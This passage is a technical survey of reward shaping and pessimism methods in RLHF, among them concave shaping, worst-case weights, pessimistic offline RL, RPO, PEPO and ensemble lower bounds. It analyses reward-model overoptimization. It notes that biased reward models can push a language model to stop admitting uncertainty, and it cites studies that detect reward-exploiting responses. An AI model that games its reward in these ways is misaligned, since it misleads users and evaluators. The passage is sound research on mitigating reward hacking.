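The second derivative f″ is negative for a curved concave function, so uncertainty lowers the average. To express the loss in units of reward, look for the certain reward μ − d that has the same shaped value. Since f(μ − d) ≈ f(μ) − f′(μ)d, the answer is

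d ≈ ½ A(μ) s², where A(z) = −f″(z)/f′(z)

Economists call A the coefficient of risk aversion. For LSC, the first derivative is 1 − σ(z) and the second is −σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so A(z) = σ(z). The penalty is close to zero for responses far below the reference and approaches half the variance for responses far above it. Other shaping functions distribute the penalty differently.

| Function of the lead z | A(z) | At z = −3 | At z = 3 |
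|---|---|---|---|
| LSC | σ(z) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Centered sigmoid | 2σ(z) − 1 | −0.91 | 0.91 |
| ELA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LELA | 1 − σ(z) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| SFELLA | 1 below 0, 1/(1 + z) above | 1 | 0.25 |
| Inada, chosen settings | 0 below 0, 1/(1 + z) above | 0 | 0.25 |

A developer worried about inflated high scores would want the penalty to be largest at the top, as it is with LSC and the centered sigmoid, whereas LELA's penalty is smallest there. Below the reference, the sigmoid's coefficient is negative, so an uncertain bad response would get a higher average shaped reward than a certain one with the same mean unshaped reward.

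All of this depends on shaping the scores before averaging them. Suppose an ensemble of three reward models gives one response scores of 5, 5 and −1, and gives another 2.5 three times. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first response wins if the developer averages and then applies any increasing function. If the developer applies LSC to each score first, again with a reference of zero, the averages are −0.44 and −0.08, and the second response wins. The first response is then worth as much as a response that all three models score at 0.59. The approximation for d gives a loss of 3.8 points here instead of the actual 2.4, because the scores are so far apart.

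Standard practice doesn't involve this kind of averaging. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model for each dimension and shaped its output. Each output is a single estimate that already blends the possibilities the preference data allow, so the curve has no spread to penalize. Training does average shaped scores over the language model's responses, but this makes it averse to variation in quality between responses rather than to the possibility that the reward model is wrong about them.

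Even with an ensemble, averaging shaped scores is not equivalent to using a lower confidence bound. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink, 2022) contrasts expected utility, which is linear in the probabilities, with criteria that are not, such as the mean minus k standard deviations. The two kinds of criteria can choose different responses. For example, a response whose reward is 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so with k = 1 its lower confidence bound is −2. A second response whose reward is certain to be 0 has a bound of 0 and wins, although its reward can never be higher than the first's. Averaging an increasing function of the reward would never favor the second response.

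The pessimistic reward of Hahami and colleagues, −β log E[e^(−r/β)], does come from shaping and then averaging. The shaping curve is −e^(−r/β), and the outer logarithm converts the average back into units of reward. The curve's coefficient A is 1/β at every score, so the penalty is about s²/(2β), which is exact if the uncertainty is Gaussian. The result approaches the plain mean as β grows and the lowest possible reward as β nears zero. Hahami and colleagues warn that a single low value can dominate the result when β is small, and that the variance term is useful only if the estimated spread tracks the reward model's real uncertainty.

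### Two worst-case formulas

Concave functions also have an adversarial interpretation. Imagine an opponent who chooses how much weight each of n scores receives, and who wants the weighted average to be as low as possible. With no restrictions, the opponent would put all the weight on the lowest score. Suppose instead that departing from equal weights carries a charge of T times the KL divergence between the chosen weights w and equal weights:

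min over w of Σ wᵢrᵢ + T Σ wᵢ log(n·wᵢ)

To solve this, let S = Σ e^(−rⱼ/T) and define vᵢ = e^(−rᵢ/T)/S. These v's are positive and add up to 1, and rᵢ = −T log vᵢ − T log S. Substituting for rᵢ turns the expression into

T · KL(w ‖ v) − T log(S/n)

The second term does not depend on w, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when w = v. The minimum of the sum is therefore −T log((1/n) Σ e^(−rᵢ/T)), which is the soft minimum. Its partial derivatives with respect to the rᵢ are the opponent's weights.

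For scores of 5, 5 and −1 with T = 1, the opponent puts 99.5% of the weight on the −1. The weighted average is −0.97, the charge is 1.06, and the soft minimum is their sum, 0.09.

Some methods use these weights directly. *MATO* (2026) adjusts the weights on several preferences while a language model writes a response. It multiplies each of the user's initial weights by e^(−R/τ), then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Here R is the reward accumulated so far on the corresponding preference, and τ plays the role of T. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) treats each step of writing as a game between the language model and the opponent, and searches numerically for the worst-case weights.

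The log-sigmoid has a similar form with one weight, p, which can be anything from 0 to 1:

log σ(z) = min over p of p·z − H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H is the binary entropy, which is largest at p = ½ and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives z = log((1 − p)/p), so p = 1 − σ(z), which is the slope of LSC. Substituting this z gives p log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(1 − p) = log(1 − p) = log σ(z). The opponent's weight p is close to 1 for low scores and close to 0 for high scores.

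Up to a constant of log 2, the LSC reward log σ(z) is the soft minimum of z and 0 at T = 1. It therefore equals the pessimistic reward of Hahami and colleagues, with β = 1, for a developer who believes that each response has a 50% chance of leading the standard by exactly z and a 50% chance of being exactly as good as the standard. Under that belief, LSC is pessimism about the reward model. But the belief does not depend on evidence, because every response gets the same 50% doubt.

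The existence of a worst-case formula therefore proves little about why shaping works. Every smooth concave function equals the minimum over its tangent lines, so an opponent who picks the line can explain any of them. (The KL penalty on the trained model has a worst-case form too, in which the opponent changes the rewards.)

When LSC is summed over dimensions, it corresponds to a separate opponent for each dimension, because each dimension has its own p and these weights need not add up to 1. For leads of −2 and −8, the weights are 0.88 and nearly 1, whereas a soft minimum with T = 1 would put 99.8% of a fixed total on the second dimension.

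### Rival estimates of one quantity

The meaning of the worst case depends on what the n scores measure. Suppose first that several reward models are all meant to measure the overall quality of a response. Each response then has only one correct score, and the weights represent how much the developer trusts each reward model. Guarding against the worst weights protects the developer from trusting the wrong model.

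Decision theorists call this motive ambiguity aversion. Strzalecki (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, illustrates it with Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiment. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people do not mind which color they bet on in either urn, but prefer to bet on the urn with known proportions. If they treated red and black as equally likely in both urns, they would have no reason to prefer one urn over the other.

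Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a model of such choices in 1989, in which the decision maker considers a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its lowest expected utility under any of them. *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2006) generalized this by replacing the fixed set with a penalty c(p) for each distribution p. An option's value is then the minimum, over all distributions, of expected utility plus penalty. A penalty of zero inside the set and infinity outside it gives Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. A penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a best guess gives the multiplier preferences that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced for economic models that might be wrong. Applied to an ensemble with equal initial trust in each member, multiplier preferences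 are the soft minimum.

*A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2002) uses a concave function instead of an opponent. In one example, a manager hears different probabilities of success from several experts and judges how credible each expert is. The manager calculates a venture's expected utility under each expert's probability, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages the transformed values, weighted by credibility. A linear φ gives ordinary averaging, while a concave φ expresses ambiguity aversion, with −φ″/φ′ as its coefficient. As that coefficient grows without limit, the rule approaches Gilboa and Schmeidler's. If φ is a negative exponential, the rule ranks options as multiplier preferences do.

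This model applies the curve to each expert's overall expectation, whereas reward shaping applies it to every score. Suppose two reward models score language models A and B. They agree that half of A's responses score 0 and half score 4, but one gives all of B's responses 0 and the other gives them all 4. Applying LSC to every score and then averaging gives both language models −0.36. If LSC instead serves as φ, with utility equal to the score, A gets −0.13, because both reward models expect an average of 2, while B still gets −0.36. Only the second calculation distinguishes variation among a language model's responses from uncertainty about which reward model is right.

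Choices alone may not show whether a decision maker is averse to risk or distrusts a probability model. Strzalecki compares one person who has the concave utility −e^(−x) and fully trusts the model with another who has the linear utility x and fears that the model is wrong, with a KL penalty of 1 per nat. The two make exactly the same choices until Strzalecki adds lotteries with known probabilities, where fear of a wrong model has no role. The person with the concave utility is still cautious about these lotteries, while the other is indifferent to risk.

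The same problem arises with shaping. If a developer shapes rewards and the resulting model is better, the reason may be that quality has diminishing returns or that the curve compensated for errors in the reward model. Training on the gold reward is the equivalent of offering a lottery with known probabilities, because there is no proxy error by construction. Any benefit that shaping still has there cannot come from hedging.

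Klibanoff and colleagues say their model has the advantage of separating how uncertain a person is from how much the person dislikes uncertainty. With Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, a larger set of distributions could reflect either more uncertainty or a stronger dislike of it. A minimum over reward models has the same problem. It can fall but not rise when a developer adds models to the ensemble, even if the new models provide better information. *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* (Epstein, 2010) uses thought experiments like Ellsberg's to challenge the claimed separation and the axioms behind it. That dispute does not affect the algebra, but it makes the curvature of φ harder to interpret as a pure measure of caution.

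### Parts of value and unknown weights

Helpfulness and harmlessness scores measure different things, so a response can be very helpful and very harmful, and both scores can be correct. Combining them with a concave function expresses a value judgment that extra helpfulness is a poor substitute for missing harmlessness, and that judgment would apply even if the reward models were perfect.

*C-MORAL* makes a claim of this kind when it argues against adding up a molecule's property scores because the search may sacrifice one property completely. Suppose the available molecules score (1, 0.1), (0.1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The sums are 1.1, 1.1 and 1.0, so the balanced molecule ranks last by sum, but it ranks first by geometric mean, since those are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.5. The argument holds only if the trade-off curve bends inward, as it does here, although the paper describes the curve as strictly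 concave, which usually means the reverse. If the balanced molecule scored (0.7, 0.7), it would rank first by sum too. The reason for preferring a balanced molecule does not depend on errors in the scores in either case.

The same is true of Yuan and colleagues' reweighting method, which they describe as a soft form of requiring every dimension. The method is useful even if each reward measures exactly what it should.

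A developer might also know every score but be unsure how much each dimension matters. With equal weights, responses scoring (1, 1) and (3, −1) both average 1. If the right weight on the first dimension could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the worst case is still 1 for the balanced response but 0.2 for the other. Each weighting gives a linear function of the scores, and the minimum over these functions is concave. Judging responses by this minimum is real pessimism, but the uncertainty is about values, so a better reward model would not remove it.

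Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018), in *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions*, study this problem in a general form. They start from a decision maker's choices between pairs of options and keep every increasing, quasi-concave rule for combining the attributes that fits those choices. Quasi-concave means that a mixture of two options is never worse than the worse of the two. They then judge each option by the rule that is least favorable to it, compared with a benchmark, and prove that this worst case is itself increasing and quasi-concave. The right rule may be unknown because there are too few observed choices or because a group cannot agree, among other reasons they mention. When a group cannot agree, using the worst case protects its least satisfied member.

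Concavity comes from the decision to guard against bad cases, not from uncertainty about the weights alone. If a fixed policy must serve everyone and the developer averages over the possible weights, the objective is still a weighted sum, with the average weights. For a language model that adapts to whatever preference weights it receives, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) treats the choice of weights during training as an adversary's move. The paper includes an example in which averaging over preferences favors a different policy than protecting against the worst preference does.

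It also matters whether the worst case applies to each response or to the average over responses. Suppose half of a language model's responses score 4 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the other half score 0 and 4. Each dimension averages 2, so the minimum of the averages is 2, but the minimum for each response is 0. If the dimensions are qualities that each response must have, the per-response minimum is the right one to use. If the scores came from rival reward models, the minimum of the averages would often make more sense, because the language model's average quality would be 2 whichever reward model was right.

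*MATO* uses the same exponential weights as a pessimist with an ensemble, but it uses them to stop some preferences from dominating others. The user sets the initial weights, and the method shifts them toward preferences that the response has neglected so far. The formula alone does not show whether the purpose is balance or protection from error.

In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) bring several of these problems into one framework. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often it takes each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a linear function of this measure, but other goals, such as exploring widely, need a nonlinear one. Because the estimated objective may be wrong, they train the policy to maximize its worst-case performance over a set of objectives, typically all those within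 a chosen distance of the estimated one.

If the set contains possible reward functions, the framework reduces to reward-robust reinforcement learning, which is pessimism about the reward. It also covers constrained reinforcement learning, in which a policy must perform a task while keeping certain costs below fixed limits. The opponent then chooses a penalty for each limit and raises it when the policy exceeds that limit. The costs and limits may be known exactly, so the minimax problem in this case need not involve any uncertainty and can simply represent a firm requirement.

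Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-70m, a very small language model, on a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and safety, and tracked whether the objective converged. It did, as the theory predicted, though the theorem assumes an objective that is strongly concave in the opponent's choice, and the objective in this test is linear in that choice. They did not check the result against a separate gold reward, so the experiments do not show whether such training reduces overoptimization.

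### What happens when a score is too low

Concave functions give the most weight to the lowest scores, including scores that are low by mistake. Suppose a response is really one point above the reference on each of two dimensions. If both scores are accurate, LSC divides the weight equally. If the second reward model outputs −2 instead of 1, the weights become 0.27 and 0.88, and the second dimension gets 77% of the total weight. The table shows the second dimension's share for three possible scores.

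| Score on the second dimension (true value 1) | Plain sum | LSC | Soft minimum, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50% | 77% | 95% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 6% | 5% |

The harm this does depends on the error. If the reward model scores every response to the prompt three points too low, it still ranks them correctly, and training puts too much weight on a dimension that was already satisfactory. The harm is greater if the low score comes from a feature that the reward model wrongly penalizes. Fein and colleagues found that reward models often underrate correct answers that begin by admitting uncertainty. If such a model scored accuracy, an honest admission of uncertainty could make accuracy look like the weakest dimension. LSC would then direct most of the training toward raising the accuracy score, and the easiest way to do so might be to stop admitting uncertainty.

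Random noise can have a similar effect. If the second score is −2 half the time and 4 the other half, it is right on average, but its average weight is 0.45 instead of 0.27. Training can therefore focus more on a dimension that is already above its reference just because its reward model is noisy.

Taking the minimum over rival estimates partly compensates for this. If at least one reward model in the ensemble is right about a response, the lowest score cannot be above the true reward. Mistakenly low scores may lead the developer to reject good responses, but a response with a high minimum really is good. There is no such guarantee when the scores measure different dimensions, because each dimension has only one score. Suppose a response's true harmlessness is −2 but the reward model gives it 4. LSC turns the 4 into −0.02, instead of the correct −2.13. Raising the mistaken score from 4 to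 10 would add less than 0.02, so the language model has almost no incentive to do it. But LSC also gives harmlessness a weight of 0.02 instead of the correct 0.88, so training shifts to helpfulness while the response is still harmful.

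## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Researchers have studied pessimism most thoroughly in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns which actions to take from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out. One example is learning which medical treatments to give from old hospital records. Another is RLHF with a fixed set of comparisons, where the actions are responses.

### Why the greedy choice favors rare actions

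In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) use a bandit to explain the difficulty. A bandit is a problem with one situation and several actions, each of which gives a random reward. The rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so the average of n observations has a standard error of 1/√n.

Suppose action A has a true mean of 0.5 and appears 1,000 times in the dataset, while action B has a true mean of 0 and appears 3 times. The standard errors are 0.03 and 0.58. A greedy rule, which picks the action with the highest average, picks B in 19% of datasets. Another million observations of A would not change this figure, because nearly all the noise comes from B. With 20 actions like B, the greedy rule picks one of them more than 98% of the time.

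A pessimistic rule that subtracts two standard errors lowers A's average by 0.06 and B's by 1.15. It then picks B in only 0.3% of datasets, and when there are 20 rare actions like B, it picks one of them in about 6%. But the rule also tends to miss a rare action when it is the better choice. If B's true mean were 1, the greedy rule would pick B in 81% of datasets and the pessimistic rule in only 15%.

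The penalty can depend on the variance of an action's outcomes as well as the number of observations, n. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews two versions. The simpler one is proportional to 1/√n and treats every action as though its outcomes varied as much as their range allows, which the review calls overly pessimistic. The other also uses the variance estimated from the data. In a large sample, this makes the penalty for an action that succeeds 99% of the time about a fifth of the penalty for one that succeeds half the time.

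### Where the proof uses the uncertainty bound

Jin and colleagues prove a general guarantee for pessimistic rules. Let μ(a) be the true mean reward of action a and m(a) its estimate. The proof needs a bound Γ(a) such that, with high probability, m(a) is within Γ(a) of μ(a) for every action at once. The rule picks the action â with the highest value of m − Γ. If a* is the best action and the bound holds, then

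- μ(â) ≥ m(â) − Γ(â), because the estimate for â is too high by at most Γ(â)
- m(â) − Γ(â) ≥ m(a*) − Γ(a*), because the rule preferred â
- m(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2Γ(a*), because the estimate for a* is too low by at most Γ(a*)

The loss, μ(a*) − μ(â), is therefore at most 2Γ(a*), which does not depend on Γ(â), the uncertainty about the action that the rule picked. For the greedy rule, the same reasoning gives a limit of Γ(a*) + Γ(â), which can be very large if the rule picked a rare action. In the example with one rare action, setting Γ to two standard errors gives a limit of 0.13 for the pessimistic rule and 1.22 for a greedy rule that picks B. The loss from picking B is 0.5, which is more than 0.13, so the pessimistic rule can't pick B unless one of the estimates is off by more than two standard errors.

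The argument works for any comparison action, not just the best one, so the pessimistic rule does nearly as well as any action the data cover well. For decisions made in sequence, the limit is the sum of 2Γ over the steps the best policy would take. Jin and colleagues assume only that the data come from the environment in which the policy will act, not that the data cover every action. They also show that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can do much better in the worst case.

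Coverage means how often the data contain the actions that a given policy would take. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measure it with a coefficient:

C(π) = average over prompts of Σ π(y | x)² / π_data(y | x)

Here π_data is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. The coefficient is the average, over the policy's own responses, of how many times more likely each response is under the policy than in the data. In the two-action example, it is about 1 for a policy that always picks A and 334 for one that always picks B. Guarantees for pessimistic methods depend on the coefficient of the policy the developer hopes to match, while guarantees for methods without pessimism depend on the largest coefficient of any policy, which is infinite if some possible response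 never appears in the data.

### The worst reward function that fits the comparisons

With preference data, the uncertainty concerns a whole reward function. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. These features could be the numbers that a language model computes just before its output layer. Maximum likelihood gives the weights that best fit the raters' choices. Zhu and colleagues' method, which they call pessimistic maximum likelihood, places a confidence set around those weights and judges each policy by its lowest average reward under any weights in the set.

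The minimum has a closed form. Let φ̄ be the policy's average features, v a fixed reference vector, and Σ the average of (φ₁ − φ₀)(φ₁ − φ₀)ᵀ over the comparisons, where φ₁ and φ₀ are the features of the two responses. Apart from a small regularizing term, the policy's estimated reward falls by

f · √((φ̄ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ̄ − v))

where f is the radius of the confidence set and shrinks as 1/√n. Suppose the compared responses differed ten times as much in accuracy as in humor, and the two differences were uncorrelated. A policy one unit above the reference in humor would then get ten times the penalty of a policy one unit above it in accuracy.

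The reference vector v is needed for the same reason that shaping needs a reference score. If a feature has the same value in every response, comparisons provide no information about its weight, so without v the penalty could be arbitrarily large. But the two references serve different purposes. Wang and colleagues chose a response that is good enough, whereas Zhu and colleagues recommend the most common feature vector in the data.

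They prove that the loss shrinks as 1/√n if the data cover the best policy. They also construct a problem with four actions in which the greedy policy, using the maximum likelihood weights, loses at least 0.1 on average regardless of the number of comparisons, while the pessimistic policy's loss still shrinks toward zero. The constant in the 1/√n bound grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, because raters who nearly always choose the same response reveal little about how much better it is. The bound also assumes that the true reward is in the confidence set. If raters share a bias toward sycophantic answers, more comparisons shrink the set around the wrong weights.

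### A supervised loss in place of the adversary

Searching a confidence set is impractical for a large neural network. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the set with an adversary who may choose any reward function r but pays for fitting the comparisons badly. The policy π maximizes the minimum over r of

η · (E[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)) + loss(r)

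Here y comes from π, y′ comes from a baseline policy, and loss(r) is the average negative log-probability of the raters' choices under r. The coefficient η sets the adversary's strength. Lowering the reward of a response that often won its comparisons greatly increases the loss, but the adversary can lower the reward of an unfamiliar response with almost no increase.

Under certain conditions, the order of the maximum and minimum does not matter, so one can solve for the policy first. For a fixed r, the best policy is the reweighted reference policy π₀ · exp(r/β)/Z, and the largest value of expected reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z. This leaves η(β log Z − r(x, y′)) + loss(r). The formula for the best policy also gives r(x, y′) = β log(π(y′ | x)/π₀(y′ | x)) + β log Z. After substitution, log Z cancels, and apart from a constant the objective to minimize is

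−ηβ · E[log π(y′ | x)] + loss(r)

The adversarial term reduces to a supervised loss that trains the language model to imitate the baseline responses. Writing r in terms of π inside loss(r) gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Regularized preference optimization (RPO) adds the supervised loss to the DPO loss, using the responses that raters chose as the baseline.

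In a small example, three responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data point is one comparison that a won against b. The DPO loss is minimized when b has zero probability, however the rest is divided between a and c, so DPO might give c half the probability. But the supervised loss −log π(a) is smallest when a has all the probability.

The bound on RPO's loss relative to any policy is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, and to the square of a coverage coefficient for that policy alone. The theorem assumes that the true reward lies between 0 and R and belongs to the family of functions available to the adversary. Exchanging the maximum and minimum is valid if this family is convex, as with rewards linear in fixed features, but the functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent need not form a convex family. The bound also contains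 the factor (1 + e^R)², which is about 22,000 for R = 5, so it is more useful for explaining why the method might work than for predicting how well it will work.

In tests on two language models with about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred RPO's responses to DPO's 56% and 54% of the time. Each figure comes from 150 comparisons, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares answers with those of a fixed GPT-4 model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. RPO also kept the probability of the chosen responses higher during training, which Liu, Lu and their coauthors interpret as less overoptimization. The higher probability is weak evidence for that interpretation, because the supervised loss raises it directly.

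### Pessimistic best-of-N

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) applies pessimism to best-of-N. Liu, Lu and Sun again assume that reward is linear in known features, but they let raters differ in reliability. The difference in reward is multiplied by the rater's reliability before the sigmoid is applied, and reliability depends on characteristics such as age and familiarity with language models. They alternate between estimating the reward weights and the reliability weights. With enough data and good starting values, the estimation errors are approximately Gaussian, so they can compute a standard error for each response's reward. Pessimistic best-of-N keeps the response with the highest lower confidence bound.

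The expected gap between the chosen response and the best of the N candidates shrinks as 1/√n and depends on how well the data cover the best candidates. But the theorem assumes that the comparisons vary in every feature direction, so every reward estimate eventually becomes accurate. Ordinary best-of-N therefore converges too, and pessimism can only help while data are limited.

For the main test, Liu, Lu and Sun fitted the reward to about 34,000 comparisons from a dataset with raters in 75 countries. They generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts and scored the selected answers with a separate gold reward model. The table shows the average gold reward for the basic rules.

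| N | Best-of-N | Pessimistic best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Pessimism helped at every N in the table, and in 12 of 15 further comparisons that combined it with other kinds of regularization. But the gains in the table were only about 1 to 2%, and both rules lost about 50 points between N = 40 and N = 128, so the lower bound did almost nothing to stop overoptimization.

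One likely reason is that the standard errors reflect only random error in the fitted weights, not the possibility that a linear reward is wrong. Another is that they may vary too little between answers. In two worked examples, one about movie reviews and one about cocktail recipes, the 95% interval for the difference between two answers is the estimate ±1.16 points. If uncertainty is that similar for most answers, subtracting it will rarely change which one scores highest.

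### Ensemble pessimism inside DPO

RPO needs a baseline policy that the data cover, and other pessimistic versions of DPO, including one with a chi-squared penalty, assume that the responses came from the reference policy. This is often false. The popular UltraFeedback dataset, for example, contains responses from many language models, including GPT-4. Barla and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the comparisons into separate parts and training a DPO-style policy on each. Their method, PEPO, gives a response a high probability only if every policy in the ensemble does.

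The guarantee depends on coverage of a single policy and does not require knowing π_data. However, Barla and colleagues prove it only for a finite list of prompts and responses, with no generalization between them. The data it requires grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. Even with 100 prompts and 100 responses to each, the theorem requires 59 policies at 95% confidence. Two or three were enough in the experiments, which used an approximation that combines the policies one token at a time.

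The test results are nevertheless better than RPO's. With DPO, the win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply, whereas with PEPO it rose and leveled off. Each method's best win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 follows, with standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points.

| Language model | PEPO | Chi-squared penalty | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
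| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

A bandit experiment tests the mechanism more clearly. The best of three actions made up 93% of the data but had a probability of only 0.00025 under the reference policy. The chi-squared method treated it as highly uncertain and rejected it. DPO failed for the opposite reason, because it relied on overestimated rewards for the two rare actions. PEPO found the best action once it had enough data. A penalty that does not reflect how often each action appears in the data can therefore do harm even when the reward estimates are good.

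### The information-bottleneck penalty

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses its internal representation of a response to keep mainly what predicts preference. During reinforcement learning, they penalize responses whose representations lie far from those of the reference policy's responses. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance,

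√((h − h̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − h̄))

where h is the response's representation, and h̄ and S are the mean and covariance for the reference policy's responses. Miao and colleagues claim that this penalty is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning in the compressed space.

Like the penalty of Zhu and colleagues, this one measures distance from a reference point and counts a given distance more heavily in directions where the data vary less. However, Σ comes from the compared responses, whereas S comes from the reference policy. If both responses in each comparison were independent samples from the reference policy, Σ would be twice S for a fixed prompt, and the penalties would differ only by a constant factor. If the comparisons came from elsewhere, a response could be far from the reference policy's output but well covered by the data, as the best action was in Barla's bandit. Even if the penalties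 were equivalent, they would guarantee good results only if the reward were close to linear in the representation and the penalty were large enough to cover the reward model's errors.

Miao and colleagues report that across 4 language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model were consistently outliers when measured by this distance, while normal responses were not. GPT-4 also rated the language models trained with the new reward model above those trained with a standard one, and adding the penalty improved the results further.

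### What concave shaping would need

LSC takes z, a response's score minus the reference score, and subtracts log(1 + e^z) from it. The table compares LSC with a lower confidence bound set two standard errors below the estimate, using the bandit's noise level.

| Lead z | Observations | Lower confidence bound | LSC reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.94 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.85 | −0.05 |
| −1 | 1,000 | −1.06 | −1.31 |
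| −1 | 3 | −2.15 | −1.31 |

The proof by Jin and colleagues would apply to LSC if LSC's penalty, log(1 + e^z), were at least as large as the error in every score. The first step of the proof requires this for whatever response training favors, so responses with high scores and poor coverage must get large penalties. The last step makes the guarantee useful only if good responses get small penalties. But LSC gives a good response with a lead of 3 a penalty of 3.05 even if the data cover it thoroughly, so the guarantee would allow a loss of 6.1 points, compared with 0.13 for the confidence bound. Concave shaping can therefore have a useful guarantee of this kind only if high scores coincide with poor coverage.

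Selecting for high scores gives some reason to expect that the top-scoring responses will be poorly covered by the data. Suppose every action's reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and half of the actions appear 1,000 times and half 3 times. About 4% of the rare actions will have an average above 1, and essentially none of the common ones will. Just as many rare actions will average below −1, so the overall correlation between score and coverage is zero. The relevant measure for shaping is how well the data cover the highest-scoring responses.

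The highest-scoring action can also have the best coverage. In Barla's bandit, the best action was also the most common, so with accurate estimates it had both the highest score and the best coverage. LSC would have given it the largest penalty.

A direct measurement would compare score and coverage across many responses. The outlier results of Miao and colleagues come closest, since responses that exploit a reward model tend to score highly. But they used GPT-4 to identify responses as exploitative instead of selecting them by score, and they measured distance from the reference policy's outputs, not from the preference data.

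The best-of-N experiment provides indirect evidence against a close match. If the standard error had depended only on the score, and had grown slowly enough that a higher score always meant a higher lower bound, the pessimistic rule would have selected the same answers as ordinary best-of-N. It selected some different answers, with a slightly higher gold reward on average.

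## Ensembles and lower confidence bounds

The most common way to estimate the uncertainty of a reward is to train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, score each response with all of them, and measure how much the scores vary. Changing only the seed can change the scores a lot. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and their scores for one answer about who created Superman varied widely.

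### Three rules and one formula

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_J of an ensemble with J members:

- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty

Using the ensemble's mean score as the reward can reduce overoptimization, because errors that differ between models partly cancel out. However, the mean is not pessimistic, since two responses with the same average score get the same reward however much the models disagree about them.

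The minimum and the variance penalty also require the models' scores to be on the same scale, but each model has its own arbitrary shift C(x) for each prompt. Suppose one model scores two responses 10 and 12, and another scores them 1 and 0. The minimum is the second model's score for both responses, so the first model has no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

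The pessimistic reward of Hahami and colleagues covers all three rules. For an ensemble it is

r̃ = −β log((1/J) Σ e^(−rⱼ/β))

which is the soft minimum of the J scores. When β is large, e^(−rⱼ/β) is close to 1 − rⱼ/β. The average of these terms is 1 minus the mean score divided by β, and taking −β log of it gives the mean. When β is close to zero, the lowest score accounts for nearly the whole sum, so r̃ approaches the minimum. Keeping one more term of the expansion for large β gives

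r̃ ≈ mean − variance/(2β)

which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β). The next term depends on how lopsided the distribution of scores is.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 3, and the other two give it −1. The mean is 2.2, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 2.56. The last column of the table shows how much of the worst-case weight falls on the two low scores.

| β | Exact formula | Mean − variance/(2β) | Weight on the two low scores |
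|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 | 27% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.56 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 93% |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.36 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.6 | 100% |

If all ten models give a second response a score of 2, its pessimistic reward is 2 at every β. This response ranks below the flagged response under the mean, but above it under the pessimistic reward when β is below about 7.

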